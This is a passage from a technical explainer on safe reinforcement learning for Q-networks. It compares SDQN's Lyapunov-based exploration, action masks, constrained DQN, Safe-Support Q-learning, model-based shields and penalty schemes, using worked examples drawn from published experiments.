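4. Training corrects errors on the transitions it draws from the buffer. The side road rarely appears among them, so its estimate stays near 2.6 and its limit near 1%.

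At a probability of 1%, the vehicle needs an average of 20 / 0.01 = 2,000 visits to collect 20 samples of the side road, and about 2,800 visits to have a 95% chance of collecting them. If contacts occur independently, 20 samples give the average number of contacts only to within about 0.35 either way. With one visit per episode, 2,000 visits take 2,000 episodes, during which the schedule in the experiments by Chow and colleagues would replace the reference policy 40 times.

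SDQN corrects underestimates of danger much faster than overestimates. If Q_D underestimated the side road's danger, the vehicle could take that road on every visit and would have 20 samples after 20 visits. The errors that remain after a long training run should therefore mostly be overestimates.

The figure of 2,000 is based on a fixed limit of 1%, but the limit should rise as the estimate improves. If each sample removed a tenth of the remaining error, SDQN would lift the restriction after 44 samples, or about 990 visits. SDQN would need more than half of those visits to collect the first seven samples.

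A false alarm can last much longer if another action uses up the allowance. Suppose the earlier shortcut, with a Lyapunov value of 1.5, is also available in the same cell. It saves ten steps, as the side road does, but its estimated extra danger is 0.5, compared with 2.0 for the side road. The linear programme gives the whole allowance to the shortcut, so the vehicle takes the shortcut with probability 4% and the side road with probability zero. It then collects no samples of the side road, although the side road is the better choice. Training on other states can still change the side road's estimate, because all states share the same network, but nothing ensures that the estimate moves in the right direction.

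Distillation can also remove an action. If the programme gives the side road 1% and the policy network learns 0%, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is only about 0.0035, so training penalises the missing 1% only slightly.

Replaying old data helps only a little. In the published set-up, SDQN draws 1,280 stored transitions for every 100 new ones, so it uses each transition about 13 times on average if the buffer discards the oldest first. But replaying an unlucky drive 13 times adds no new evidence about whether that drive was typical. The prioritised buffer in the pseudocode would replay surprising transitions more often, but only those the vehicle had already collected.

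### Where false alarms are likely

The theory requires a feasible starting policy, but a very cautious one may produce very little data. A vehicle that always follows the same 40-move route visits at most 41 of the grid's 625 cells, not counting those it slips into. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes a similar problem with methods that improve a known policy from stored data, because they often need that policy to explore well.

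The randomised starting policy in Chow and colleagues' experiments probably filled the early buffer with a wide range of actions. The experiments were therefore a difficult test of safety but an easy test of exploration, and they don't show how SDQN learns when it starts from a cautious controller.

SDQN explores too little when the budget is tight. Suppose the reference policy takes 100 steps and makes no contacts. The allowance is 0.05 with a budget of 5 and 0.01 with a budget of 1. If an action's estimated extra danger is 2, its limit is 2.5% with the larger budget and 0.5% with the smaller, so collecting 20 samples takes 800 or 4,000 visits. Exploration and task performance also share the same budget, so the allowance shrinks as the policy improves by taking more risk, even if the vehicle hasn't explored enough.

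A good route far from the known one is harder to learn about because the vehicle has to make several unusual choices in a row. If the probability of taking the needed turn is limited to 10% at each of three junctions, the vehicle completes the route once every 1,000 episodes on average, and 20 complete drives take about 20,000 episodes. Partial drives provide some data, but their targets depend on Q_D's estimates for the next cells. Those estimates are unreliable if the vehicle has rarely been there, so the first samples may only replace one poor estimate with another.

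**Rare dangers** can make an action look either too safe or too dangerous. Suppose an action has a constraint cost of 50 once in 1,000 uses and zero otherwise, so its true average is 0.05. After 20 samples, there is a 98% chance that the vehicle has seen no accident, in which case the action looks perfectly safe. If it has seen one, the average in its data is 50 / 20 = 2.5, 50 times too high. The resulting limit on the action then keeps the vehicle from collecting the hundreds of harmless samples that would bring the average down.

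In the last case, states look alike but differ in risk. Suppose the buffer holds 900 transitions from a crossing where the vehicle always hits an obstacle and 20 from a similar crossing where it never does. A network that can't yet distinguish the two crossings will estimate about 900 / 920 = 0.98 contacts for both. More visits to the safe crossing would help if the two inputs differ in some detail. If the inputs are identical, as can happen when an obstacle is just outside the vehicle's view, only memory or a better sensor can distinguish the crossings.

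### Adding random moves

Bringing back ε-greedy exploration would collect data faster, but SDQN's guarantee doesn't cover random moves. With 10% random moves and four actions, the probability of taking the side road rises from 1% to about 3.4%, so the vehicle has 20 samples after about 590 visits instead of 2,000. The random moves would teach the network which actions are dangerous by having the vehicle take them.

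SDQN's smoother variant, which rewards randomness, stays within the limit at every state and gives every action some probability. But in the example with the shortcut, the side road's probability never exceeds about three in a million, no matter how large the reward for randomness is. The limit applies to estimated danger, and the side road's danger is overestimated, so trying it uses up more of the limit than trying any other action.

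Chow and colleagues describe another option for SDPI, the learned version of safe policy iteration. Instead of switching completely to the new policy, SDPI can mix it with the old one:

$$\pi_{k+1} = (1-\alpha)\,\pi_k + \alpha\,\pi'.$$

The constant α, described as controlling safety and exploration, is the weight each update gives the new solution when mixing it with the old policy. With α at 0.1, an action that starts at 25% and gets zero in every new solution still has a probability of 8.7% after ten updates. If the old policy is feasible, the mixture also satisfies the Lyapunov limit, because both of its parts do. SDQN could use the same rule, but the rule only preserves variety that already exists, and a starting policy that never takes the side road has none to preserve.

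### What experiments have measured

The false alarm is a deduction from SDQN's formulas. The published results include return and constraint cost, but not how many cells the vehicle visited or how often it tried each action. A low return alone doesn't establish under-exploration, because over-restriction also lowers return.

The closest measurement is of Jeddi and colleagues' method, which contains SDQN. It reached the highest return earlier with a budget of 5 than with a budget of 1. This fits the argument about tight budgets, but a smaller budget also slows the agent even when it knows all the costs. The method chooses its actions differently from SDQN, so this result doesn't measure SDQN's own learning speed.

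Other algorithms provide more direct evidence. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) trains a safety critic that deliberately overestimates the probability of failure. An extra training term raises the estimate for actions the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions in the buffer. The two effects largely cancel for familiar actions, so the critic mainly overestimates the risk of unfamiliar ones. The agent redraws any action whose estimate is above a threshold, up to 100 times, and if none passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimate.

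Caution about unfamiliar actions is close to a deliberate false alarm. It can slow learning, but it doesn't always. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested it on simulated driving, block-pushing and walking tasks, with four runs per setting. Reward grew more slowly under stricter limits on the probability of failure. But at a limit of 3%, the method learned about as well as the unconstrained algorithm or better, with far fewer failures.

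One likely reason is that a failure ended the episode in these tasks. An agent that falls over after 50 of 500 steps loses the other 450 steps of data, so avoiding failure gives it more experience. SDQN doesn't get this benefit on the grid, where the vehicle can drive over an obstacle and continue.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove a bound on how quickly the policy approaches the best reward, and the bound gets worse as the permitted probability of failure falls. One term in the bound contains 1 minus that probability, which rises only from 0.97 to 1 when the limit drops from 3% to zero, so the experiments are better evidence of the slowdown.

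Yang (2023), in *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, measured coverage directly with *state entropy*, which is high when an agent spreads its visits evenly over many states. On the 25-by-25 grid, equal visits to all 625 cells would give an entropy of about 6.4, and equal visits to only 41 cells would give about 3.7. Yang compared methods on five tasks with no reward for reaching a goal, with ten runs each. MEPOL, which maximises state entropy without enforcing the safety limit, explored very widely on all five tasks but broke the limit. Two Lagrangian methods learned safe policies.

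A safety limit is meant to reduce coverage somewhat. If 30% of the grid's cells are obstacles, equal visits to all the clear cells would give an entropy of about 6.1. A drop from 6.4 to 6.1 could therefore be harmless, but a drop to 3.7 means that the agent is missing clear cells too. A test of SDQN should count visits to clear cells separately.

Another of Yang's experiments shows more clearly that low coverage can slow learning. Yang trained two safe agents as guides for another agent, the student, which had to learn a new task. One guide earned an extra reward for covering distance, and it explored much more of the map than the other, which stayed in a small area. Both let the student collect data safely, but the student with the wide-ranging guide needed fewer interactions to learn a good policy. Since the main difference was the reward for distance, this is good evidence that a safe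 agent can explore too little for later learning, but it isn't evidence that SDQN does.

### Remedies and their assumptions

**Uncertainty estimates** could separate a suspected danger from a known one. If five networks all put an action's extra danger near 2, the agent probably has good evidence against it. If their estimates range from 0 to 4, the action may be worth testing. Jeddi and colleagues train several networks on different resamples of the data and randomly switch off parts of them (dropout) to get a range of predictions. The agent then picks the action with the lowest value of

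$$\lambda_e\, \mathbb{E}[P] + \lambda_v \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[P]},$$

where P is the predicted probability of breaking the constraint. The first weight, λ_e, penalises expected danger, and the second, λ_v, penalises uncertainty. Jeddi and colleagues warn that a large penalty on uncertainty discourages exploration and prevents the agent from learning the best policy. They set λ_v to −2000, and a negative weight in a sum that the agent minimises favours uncertain actions.

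The stated reason for the choice of weight is that the SDQN part of the method guarantees safety during exploration. This reason is weak because SDQN has no such guarantee when networks estimate the costs. The remedy also assumes that the networks disagree where they lack data. Networks trained on similar data can all make the same mistake, and their agreement then makes a false alarm look like a well-established danger.

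Another remedy is **a separate exploration phase**, in which the agent can make mistakes without causing harm. Yang trains the guide in a controlled setting, such as a laboratory, that allows unsafe actions but records them. Two established methods that started by copying a pretrained policy into a new agent were no safer on the new task. Yang's student instead learned to imitate the guide while its own policy was unreliable, and the two shared control during training.

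In *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments*, Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta (2024) used the practice phase to learn where random moves are risky. Their agent practised for 4,000 episodes on a 10-by-10 grid with a moving obstacle, choosing 60% of its moves at random. They then trained a classifier to recognise states from which the agent might hit the obstacle within two steps. On new 15-by-15 grids, the agent explored at random except in the states the classifier flagged, where it followed a fixed safe policy of waiting or moving out of the way. They report significantly fewer violations than with ordinary random exploration.

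SDQN requires a harmless practice environment that behaves like the real one, and a safe policy written in advance. Its classifier was right in about 92% of cases. If it wrongly flags a state as unsafe, the agent won't explore there unless someone retrains the classifier.

SDQN could use practice data more directly, because it can learn from stored transitions produced by any policy. A designer could fill the buffer with varied practice drives and train Q_D on them before the vehicle leaves the laboratory. This would remove many false alarms, provided that actions have the same consequences outside the laboratory as inside it.

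**Optimism about reward with pessimism about cost** is the most systematic of these remedies. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang (2021) permit an action only if its estimated cost plus a margin for uncertainty is below a limit. The agent takes the permitted action with the highest optimistic estimate of reward, so it favors actions that might turn out to be good. As data accumulates, the margin shrinks and the agent can try more actions. Amani et al. prove that, with high probability, the agent never breaks the limit. The total reward it loses compared with the best safe policy grows roughly with the square root of the number of actions taken, so the average loss per action roughly halves when the number of actions quadruples.

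The proof relies on strong assumptions. The agent must know a safe action in every state, and rewards, costs and transitions must all be linear in known features. The limit also applies to each step rather than to the whole episode. Linearity matters most for false alarms, because it lets the agent infer the cost of an action it has never tried from the costs of actions it has.

If the agent doesn't know how far the safe action's cost is below the limit, it must first repeat that action to find out, even if its algorithm is designed to explore safely. The number of repetitions grows with the inverse square of this distance, so a tight limit requires many. With costs between 0 and 1 and 10,000 episodes, a distance of 0.5 requires between about 590 and 2,360 repetitions, and a distance of 0.25 requires four times as many.

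Adding the same optimism to SDQN would not make it explore the side road. The shortcut saves ten steps for 0.5 of extra danger, or 20 steps per unit of danger. The side road's estimated extra danger is 2.0, so the linear programme would prefer it to the shortcut only if it saved more than 40 steps. The usual route has only 30 steps left, so even assuming that the side road led straight to the destination would not be enough. A pessimistic cost estimate would make the side road even less attractive. Amani and colleagues avoid this problem because their agent can learn about a forbidden action from the permitted ones. SDQN's networks also generalise from one action to another, but without a known margin of error.

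## What changes when unsafe actions are excluded in advance?

SDQN has to learn from experience which actions are dangerous, so it makes contact with hazards while it learns, and one false alarm can keep it off a safe road for thousands of visits. A designer who already knows which actions are dangerous can use an *action mask* to remove them from the agent's choices. The agent then doesn't need to try those actions to learn to avoid them, and it can't select them when it explores at random.

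The standard of safety changes too. A mask acts at every step, so it suits the strictest of the three standards described earlier, never entering a forbidden state. But someone has to specify what is dangerous, and the agent can still act unsafely if that information is wrong or incomplete.

### Masking the choice and the target

The simplest approach is to train a DQN as usual and apply the mask only when the agent acts. *Deep Constrained Q-learning* shows with a small example that this can give poor results. The example, adapted here to the vehicle, has two junctions. At the first, the vehicle can take either a valley road worth 2 or a hill road that leads to the second junction. There, one branch is worth 3 but crosses a forbidden bridge, and the other is worth 1.

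Without discounting, ordinary Q-learning gives the hill road a value of max(3, 1) = 3, so the vehicle takes it instead of the valley road. At the second junction, the mask removes the bridge, so the vehicle has to take the branch worth 1. It never breaks a rule, but it chose the hill road for a reward that the mask prevents it from collecting.

The constrained DQN also applies the mask inside the learning target:

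$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a' \in S(s')} Q(s', a'),$$

where S(s′) is the set of allowed actions in the next state. The hill road is now worth 1, so the vehicle takes the valley road and gets 2. SDQN's target has the same advantage.

The mask must also apply during exploration. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes a masked DQN that explores by choosing among only the allowed actions with equal probability.

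A designer could instead add a penalty to the reward and let the agent learn that the bridge is forbidden. *Deep Constrained Q-learning* compares masking with an infinite penalty for entering a forbidden state, using larger versions of the example with one to ten misleading branches. The masked agent needed 25% fewer samples to find the best policy when there was one branch, and up to 90% fewer when there were ten. The difference measures how much it helps to know the forbidden states beforehand, since the agent with the penalty had to discover them.

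### Limits on the next action and on the next few seconds

A *single-step constraint* depends only on the current state and action. For example, a lane change that would take a car off the road gets a signal of 1, every other action gets 0, and the limit is 0. With several constraints, the agent may take only actions that satisfy all of them.

Some rules concern a series of actions, such as a limit of two lane changes in ten seconds. For these, the constrained DQN learns a *truncated multi-step constraint*. It estimates the sum of a signal j over a fixed number of steps, where j is 1 for a lane change and 0 otherwise. The estimate for one step has the target j, and each longer estimate builds on the one before:

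$$y_1 = j, \qquad y_h = j + J_{h-1}(s', a^*),$$

where a\* is the allowed action with the highest Q-value in the next state. With steps of two seconds, J₅ covers ten seconds. Suppose the network expects 1.3 further lane changes in the four steps after a lane change. The total is 1 + 1.3 = 2.3, which exceeds the limit of 2, so the mask removes the lane change.

The fixed horizon makes the limit easy to interpret. With a discounted sum and γ = 0.99, a lane change 100 seconds (50 steps) away would still count 0.61 times as much as an immediate one, and the designer would have to work out which limit on the discounted sum corresponds to two changes in ten seconds.

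The fixed horizon also has a drawback, because harm that begins after twelve seconds doesn't count. J₅ is a learned average, so some ten-second periods can exceed the limit, just as some episodes can exceed SDQN's budget. This is tolerable for a comfort rule but would be weak protection against collisions, for which *Deep Constrained Q-learning* uses single-step constraints.

### Lane changes in simulation and on recorded traffic

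The main test in *Deep Constrained Q-learning* takes place on a motorway in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. The agent decides whether to stay in its lane, move left or move right, while a SUMO controller handles acceleration and the distance to the car ahead. The reward is 1 at the desired speed and falls in proportion to the deviation, so driving at 90 km/h instead of 120 earns 0.75. The mask enforces three rules:

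- **Safety:** a planner that assumes constant speeds rejects lane changes that would leave too small a gap, and the car can't leave the road.
- **Keeping right:** the car must move right if its own lane and the lane to its right are clear for more than ten seconds of driving. A similar rule prevents needless moves to the left.
- **Comfort:** the car may make at most two lane changes in ten seconds, according to the learned estimate.

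The experiment compared the constrained DQN with three alternatives. One applied the mask only at action time, one subtracted penalties from the reward, and one added penalties to the training loss. All four learned from the same 500,000 transitions, which a random policy had collected beforehand. Each of the two penalty methods was run with 50 random settings, and the comparison used, for each, the setting with the fewest violations among those where the agent still changed lanes.

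The results are averages over ten training runs, with 20 to 80 vehicles on the road. Only the constrained DQN obeyed all three rules at every step, and it also drove fast. With the penalty methods, the car either drove fast with many violations or slowly with few. Masking only at action time did worst, because the car never changed lanes.

The plots in this comparison count only breaches of the comfort and keep-right rules, not collisions, because the methods with penalties also used the safety rule when choosing actions and never broke it. The test is good evidence that a mask in the target improves driving under several rules. It doesn't show how safely a constrained DQN explores, because a different policy had already collected the data.

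A further experiment used about 20,000 transitions, including about 5,000 lane changes, from HighD, a set of 147 hours of overhead recordings of German motorways. A constrained DQN that learned only from these recordings then drove in SUMO. With 20 to 40 vehicles, it did as well as the version that learned in simulation, but the two differed more with 50 or more vehicles. It also outperformed the network that learned in SUMO and used the mask only when choosing actions, though that network was easy to beat because it never changed lanes.

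### Learning from a policy that stays in the safe set

Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, use a *behaviour policy*, π_b, to collect all the agent's training data, instead of listing forbidden actions. They assume that π_b never leaves a set of safe states. It can be far from optimal, but it must vary its actions enough for the agent to compare them. A designer can write π_b by hand or train it to imitate recordings that contain no unsafe states.

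An agent with only safe data has no evidence of what happens elsewhere, so its network may give high values to actions it has never seen. To counter this, the learning target includes a charge for departing from the behaviour policy. The charge is a weight κ (λ in the paper) times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The best compromise between value and charge gives the target

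$$y = r + \gamma\, \kappa \ln \sum_{a'} \pi_b(a' \mid s')\, \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s',a')}{\kappa}\right),$$

and the learned policy is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_b(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\big(Q(s,a)/\kappa\big)}{\sum_{a'} \pi_b(a' \mid s)\, \exp\!\big(Q(s,a')/\kappa\big)}.$$

Suppose the behaviour policy takes action a 80% of the time and action b 20% of the time, with Q-values of 10 and 12. With κ = 1, the logarithmic term is about 10.8, whereas ordinary Q-learning would use 12. The learned policy takes b 65% of the time. A smaller κ would move the term towards 12 and make b more likely, while a larger κ would move it towards 10.4, the average value under the behaviour policy.

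If the behaviour policy never takes an action c, the learned policy never takes it either, because it multiplies c's probability of zero by an exponential, and the result is zero however high c's Q-value is. This is the intended protection when c is dangerous, but it also rules out c when it is a safe shortcut that the designer overlooked.

With a finite list of actions, this rule can preserve safety over a whole episode. The learned policy can only produce sequences of actions that the behaviour policy could have produced. If none of those sequences reaches an unsafe state, the learned policy can't reach one either.

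In practice, Lim and colleagues replace π_b in both formulas with a smoothed version that gives every action a small probability, because the divergence isn't well defined when a probability is zero. They argue that this doesn't affect safety, since the unsmoothed policy collects the data. That is true during data collection, but the formula for the learned policy also uses the smoothed probabilities. Suppose smoothing spreads 3% of the probability equally over the three actions, so that c gets 1%. If the network wrongly estimates the value of c at 15, the learned policy takes c about 39% of the time, and the agent has no data on c to correct the estimate.

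### Tests on a frozen lake and a balancing pole

Lim and colleagues first tested the method on FrozenLake, a 4-by-4 grid of ice with holes in it. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing for falling into a hole. The handwritten behaviour policy gives zero probability to moves that lead into a hole. Over five runs, both ordinary Q-learning and the new method learned to reach the goal more often than the behaviour policy that supplied their data. The new method learned faster and varied less between runs.

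The second test was CartPole, in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright for up to 500 steps. The episode ends if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, and Lim and colleagues count any tilt beyond 9 degrees as unsafe. The behaviour policy imitates a conventional controller, with some randomness added. The comparison included a plain DQN and several methods designed to learn from stored data, all using the same behaviour policy.

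With two discrete actions, the new method consistently reached the best possible performance, while most of the others failed or were unstable. With continuous forces, it learned steadily from the handwritten policy but did poorly when the behaviour policy came from recordings. Lim and colleagues attribute this to errors in the imitation. Some of the other methods did better with recordings because they could go beyond the recorded actions.

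Among policies with returns near the maximum of 500, the new method had the lowest share of episodes that went beyond 9 degrees in almost all settings. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that their formulation still allows a small chance of unsafe visits in practice. None of the competing methods had a safety constraint, so the experiment doesn't show how the method compares with SDQN or a constrained DQN.

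### Shields built from a model

A *shield* checks the agent's actions against a formal model of how the system moves, and it has to look further ahead than the next state. Suppose a vehicle moves at three cells per step, with four free cells between it and a wall, and can slow down by one cell per step. If it keeps its speed, it ends this step with one free cell left. It can then slow only to two cells per step, so it hits the wall. A mask that checks only the next state would allow the vehicle to keep its speed, leaving it with no safe action on the following step.

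A shield avoids this by working backwards. It deletes every state from which all actions could lead to a crash, then every state from which all actions could lead to a crash or a deleted state, and repeats this until there are no more states to delete. Here it deletes "speed three, one free cell", so the vehicle has to brake a step earlier. The vehicle then moves two cells, then one, and stops with a cell to spare. Krasowski and colleagues give the general result that if the first state passes this kind of check, there is always a verified action that keeps the system safe until the episode ends.

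An early shield by Alshiekh and colleagues (2018) starts from rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "never enter this area". A computer builds the shield by combining these rules with a model of the environment. The agent submits a ranked list of actions, and the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one. If none of the listed actions is safe, it picks another safe action at random. The time needed to build the shield grows exponentially with the number of states, so it works only for small problems.

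### Results for provably safe Q-networks

Krasowski and colleagues compared three ways of enforcing a verified set of safe states. *Masking* limits the agent's choice to safe actions beforehand. *Replacement* swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, and *projection* swaps it for the closest safe one. The tasks were to balance an inverted pendulum and to hold a simulated quadrotor steady under bounded random disturbances. They trained agents with each method using five learning algorithms, including DQN, and ten random seeds.

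The table shows the average reward of the trained DQNs, where values closer to zero are better. The networks learned without an extra penalty for unsafe actions, and the replacement method used randomly chosen safe actions.

| Method | Pendulum | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | −0.07 | −0.15 |
| Replacement | −0.07 | −0.05 |
| Projection | −0.07 | −0.09 |

None of these DQNs broke the safety limit. On the pendulum, an unprotected DQN also averaged −0.07, so protection did not worsen the average there. On the quadrotor, the masked DQN had the lowest average, but its standard deviation was 0.16, so a few poor episodes could explain much of the difference.

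Across the five algorithms, replacement did best on average, and the protected agents generally learned as fast as the unprotected ones or faster. One likely reason is that they had fewer actions to explore. The unprotected algorithms still broke the safety limit during training even after their performance had levelled off. But these tasks suit shields because their equations are known and the disturbances have a fixed maximum. The pendulum also has only two state variables and the quadrotor six. Krasowski and colleagues report that one step in calculating the safe actions takes too much computation for systems with many more state variables.

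### When the knowledge of danger is wrong

| Method | Source of the knowledge | If no action seems safe |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained DQN | The designer's rules and motion planner, plus learned estimates for multi-step rules | In the driving test, staying in lane always counts as safe |
| Safe-Support Q-learning | The author of the behaviour policy, or whoever selected the recordings | The behaviour policy still supplies an action, which may be unsafe |
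| Shield | The author of the formal model and the safety rules | The system needs a fallback, such as an emergency stop |

Excluding actions too strictly permanently limits what the agent can achieve. A constrained DQN never takes a lane change that its planner wrongly rejects, and more driving experience does not make the planner less strict. Safe-Support Q-learning likewise never takes a good action that is missing from the behaviour policy. Krasowski and colleagues warn that an overcautious shield could leave a car standing at the side of the road forever.

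In the standard grid, a shield that tolerated no risk would rule out every action because the vehicle can slip at random. The designer could use a weaker mask that only stops the vehicle from steering onto obstacles. On a clear route of 40 moves through terrain with 30% obstacles, slips would cause about 40 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.6 contacts per episode. That is far below a budget of 5, but the vehicle could never use the rest of the budget to take a shortcut across obstacles.

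If the prior knowledge rules out too little, the agent can do harm without breaking a rule. Suppose a car 40 metres behind in the next lane is 5 metres per second faster. A planner that assumes constant speeds calculates that the car will close the gap in eight seconds, but if the car accelerates by 2 metres per second every second, it takes only about 4.3. The mask may then allow a lane change that leads to a collision. Shields fail in a similar way when their model is wrong. If a wet road doubles the time the vehicle needs to slow down, braking four cells from the wall is too late, even though the shield has verified that action as safe.

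If the behaviour policy sometimes takes dangerous actions, Safe-Support Q-learning can learn to take them more often. Suppose the behaviour policy takes a dangerous action 1% of the time, and the action's estimated value is 5 higher than that of the only alternative. With κ = 1, the learned policy takes the dangerous action about 60% of the time. If the harm lowers the reward, the estimate should fall as data comes in. If it doesn't, as when tilting the pole past 9 degrees carries no penalty, the method has no other way to learn to avoid the action.

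Some shields can detect that their model is wrong. Krasowski and colleagues describe work by Fulton and Platzer (2018), who add a second monitor that compares the model with the transitions the agent has observed. Their guarantee holds if the initial model is correct. A later version starts with several models and requires at least one of them to be correct at all times.

A mask can also leave no permitted action. On the standard grid, about 0.8% (0.3⁴) of the cells away from the edge have obstacles on all four sides. A vehicle that starts in or slips into one of these cells can't move without breaking the rule, and it has no option to wait. The driving test in *Deep Constrained Q-learning* avoids this by always treating staying in lane as safe. Safety takes priority when rules conflict, so if the keep-right rule requires a lane change that the planner rejects, the car stays in its lane.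 Staying in lane is only safe if SUMO's controller can always brake in time for the car ahead.

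## What changes when the network learns danger from penalties or a second Q-function?

When nobody can specify the dangerous actions for a mask, the agent has to learn them from experience. A designer can lower the reward when harm occurs, so that an ordinary Q-network learns to avoid it. The designer can also train a safety critic, a second Q-function that estimates only danger. Both approaches need less prior knowledge than a mask, but the agent has to cause some harm before it can learn to prevent harm. Kandel and Moura argue in *Safe Wasserstein Constrained Deep Q-Learning* that without prior information about the environment, no agent can act safely without violating its constraints to some degree.

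### A penalty that starts when the budget runs out

In *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, Jiang and colleagues give their Safe DQN an extra input, the constraint cost so far in the episode. The network learns from a modified reward:

$$\tilde r_t = \begin{cases} r_t & \text{if } C_t + d_t \le d_0,\\[2pt] r_t - \lambda\,(C_t + d_t)/\gamma^t & \text{if this step takes the total over } d_0,\\[2pt] r_t - \lambda\, d_t/\gamma^t & \text{if the total was already over } d_0. \end{cases}$$

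Here Cₜ is the total constraint cost before step t, dₜ is the cost of the current step, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Contacts within the budget carry no penalty. The step that exceeds the budget is penalized for the total cost so far, including its own, and each later contact adds its own penalty. Dividing by γᵗ cancels the discount, so exceeding the budget always lowers an episode's discounted return by λ times its total constraint cost. With a budget of 5 and λ = 10, an episode with five contacts has no penalty, but one with six has a penalty of 60.

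The division also makes the penalty depend on the step number t, which the network doesn't receive. With γ = 0.99, the penalty for the same contact is 2.7 times as large at step 100 as at the start, and the network can only learn an average of the two.

### How large the penalty has to be

Jiang and colleagues prove properties of the best policy for different values of λ. Let Ψ\* be the highest return without any constraint, and Ψ̄ the highest return of a policy that stays within the budget in every episode.

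| Size of λ | What the best policy satisfies |
|---|---|
| 0 | No limit |
| At least (Ψ\* − Ψ̄) / φ\* | Average constraint cost within the budget |
| At least (Ψ\* − Ψ̄) / (α d₀) | Probability of an over-budget episode at most α |
| Infinite | Every episode within the budget |

φ\* is the budget minus the highest average cost per episode that any policy accumulates, counting episodes that exceed the budget as zero.

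Suppose a vehicle can take a short road of 10 steps with eight contacts or a long road of 50 steps with none. Each step loses 1 point, and the budget is 5 contacts. Then Ψ\* − Ψ̄ = 40 and φ\* = 5, so a λ of 8 guarantees a feasible average. To guarantee that fewer than 1% of episodes go over budget, the theorem requires a λ of 40 / (0.01 × 5) = 800. But any λ above 5 is enough for both here, because the penalty for eight contacts then exceeds the 40 points saved by taking the short road.

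The theorem for the average guarantees a feasible policy but not the best one. Here, the best feasible policy takes the short road in five episodes out of eight, for an average of 25 steps. A penalised agent can't learn this mixture because it always takes the short road if λ is below 5 and never takes it if λ is above 5. SDQN can approach the mixture because its policy assigns a probability to each action.

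The bounds do not always exist. If a third road has exactly five contacts in every episode, φ\* is zero and no finite λ meets the condition for the average. The proofs also require at least one policy that never exceeds the budget. On the 8-by-8 grid described earlier, random moves can carry the agent through several pits under any policy, which leaves Ψ̄ undefined and the bounds impossible to calculate.

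Two variants of the penalty correspond more exactly to a limit. One subtracts the same amount for every over-budget episode, which limits the probability of such episodes. The other penalizes only the excess over the budget, which limits the average excess. With λ = 10 and 200 steps, an episode with eight contacts loses 80 under the original penalty, 2,000 under the fixed penalty and 30 under the excess penalty. In both variants the designer chooses λ, which determines the limit, so a designer who wants a limit of exactly 1% has to search for the right λ. Ray and colleagues saw the same difficulty in ordinary penalties.

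### A penalty that never rises

Safe DQN starts with a high λ and lowers it to avoid unnecessary caution. After each block of episodes, it multiplies λ by 0.95 if every episode in the block stayed within the budget. Otherwise it leaves λ unchanged. It never raises λ or lets it fall below a floor.

In the two-road example, a λ of 8 keeps the vehicle on the long road. After ten clean blocks, λ has fallen to 8 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 4.8, and the short road becomes the better choice. The vehicle then makes eight contacts per episode, and the schedule cannot raise λ back above 5. Only a floor above 5 would prevent this, so the designer's choice of floor matters more for safety than the schedule. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the starting value and the floor may need tuning for each environment. On a real vehicle, that tuning would cause further collisions.

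The agent explores by choosing at random from all actions, without checking whether they fit the budget. Its other choices use only the Q-values, so nothing discourages an over-budget action until the network has learned from penalties, which the agent receives only when it exceeds the budget.

Random moves can also keep the schedule from lowering the penalty. If exploration takes 2% of episodes over the budget and a block has 100 episodes, only about 13% of blocks (0.98¹⁰⁰) have no episode over the budget. The penalty may then stay high long after the agent's deliberate choices have become safe.

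### Tests of the penalty

The tests of fixed penalties used Safe SAC, a companion algorithm that trains a policy network, so the results are only indirect evidence about Safe DQN. Safe SAC also rejects actions when the cost so far plus the estimated future cost exceeds the budget. On the grid, penalties of 1, 5 and 10 worked well, while 0.001 was much like no penalty. On a simulated motorway, Jiang and colleagues recommend only a penalty of 1, and larger penalties led to behaviour close to the worst-case policy, which never exceeds the budget.

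Part of the safety at λ = 1 probably came from rejecting actions, because at that value an episode with a constraint cost of 4 loses only 4 points, the same as it would lose for four extra steps. But the rejection rule wasn't sufficient on its own. Without the penalty, the agent didn't perform well within the budget on the grid, and on the motorway it was safe but too cautious. Safe DQN has no rejection rule, so it may be more sensitive to λ than these tests suggest.

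The motorway has four lanes and 50 other vehicles that act at random. The constraint is a traffic rule that limits the time the agent spends above a set speed in the rightmost lane. Collisions only lower the reward by 1 and don't count towards this limit, so the agent can stay within it and still crash. Safe SAC earned high rewards within the limit, while Safe DQN converged slowly.

Safe DQN failed completely at a related task, merging with other traffic. Jiang and colleagues attribute both results to the larger state, which requires the network to learn the value of each situation for every possible cost so far. In another task, the agent had to cross a square with a puddle in the middle, taking at most eight steps in the water. Safe DQN always stayed within this limit but never reached the goal.

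### Penalties that the network forgets

A network can also forget a penalty it has learned. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) points out that a DQN's replay buffer eventually discards old experience. If the buffer holds 10,000 transitions and the agent avoids a cliff for 10,000 steps, no falls remain in it. Further training can then change the network's value estimate for driving towards the cliff, and the agent may have to fall again to relearn the danger. Safe DQN could have the same problem, although its random exploration keeps adding some over-budget episodes to the buffer.

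The remedy is an early form of safety critic. Lipton and colleagues train a separate *fear model*, F, to predict the probability of a catastrophe within a fixed number of steps, called the fear radius. They keep the states that preceded catastrophes in a buffer of their own, so that the model never runs out of examples. The Q-network's target becomes

$$y = r + \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - \lambda F(s').$$

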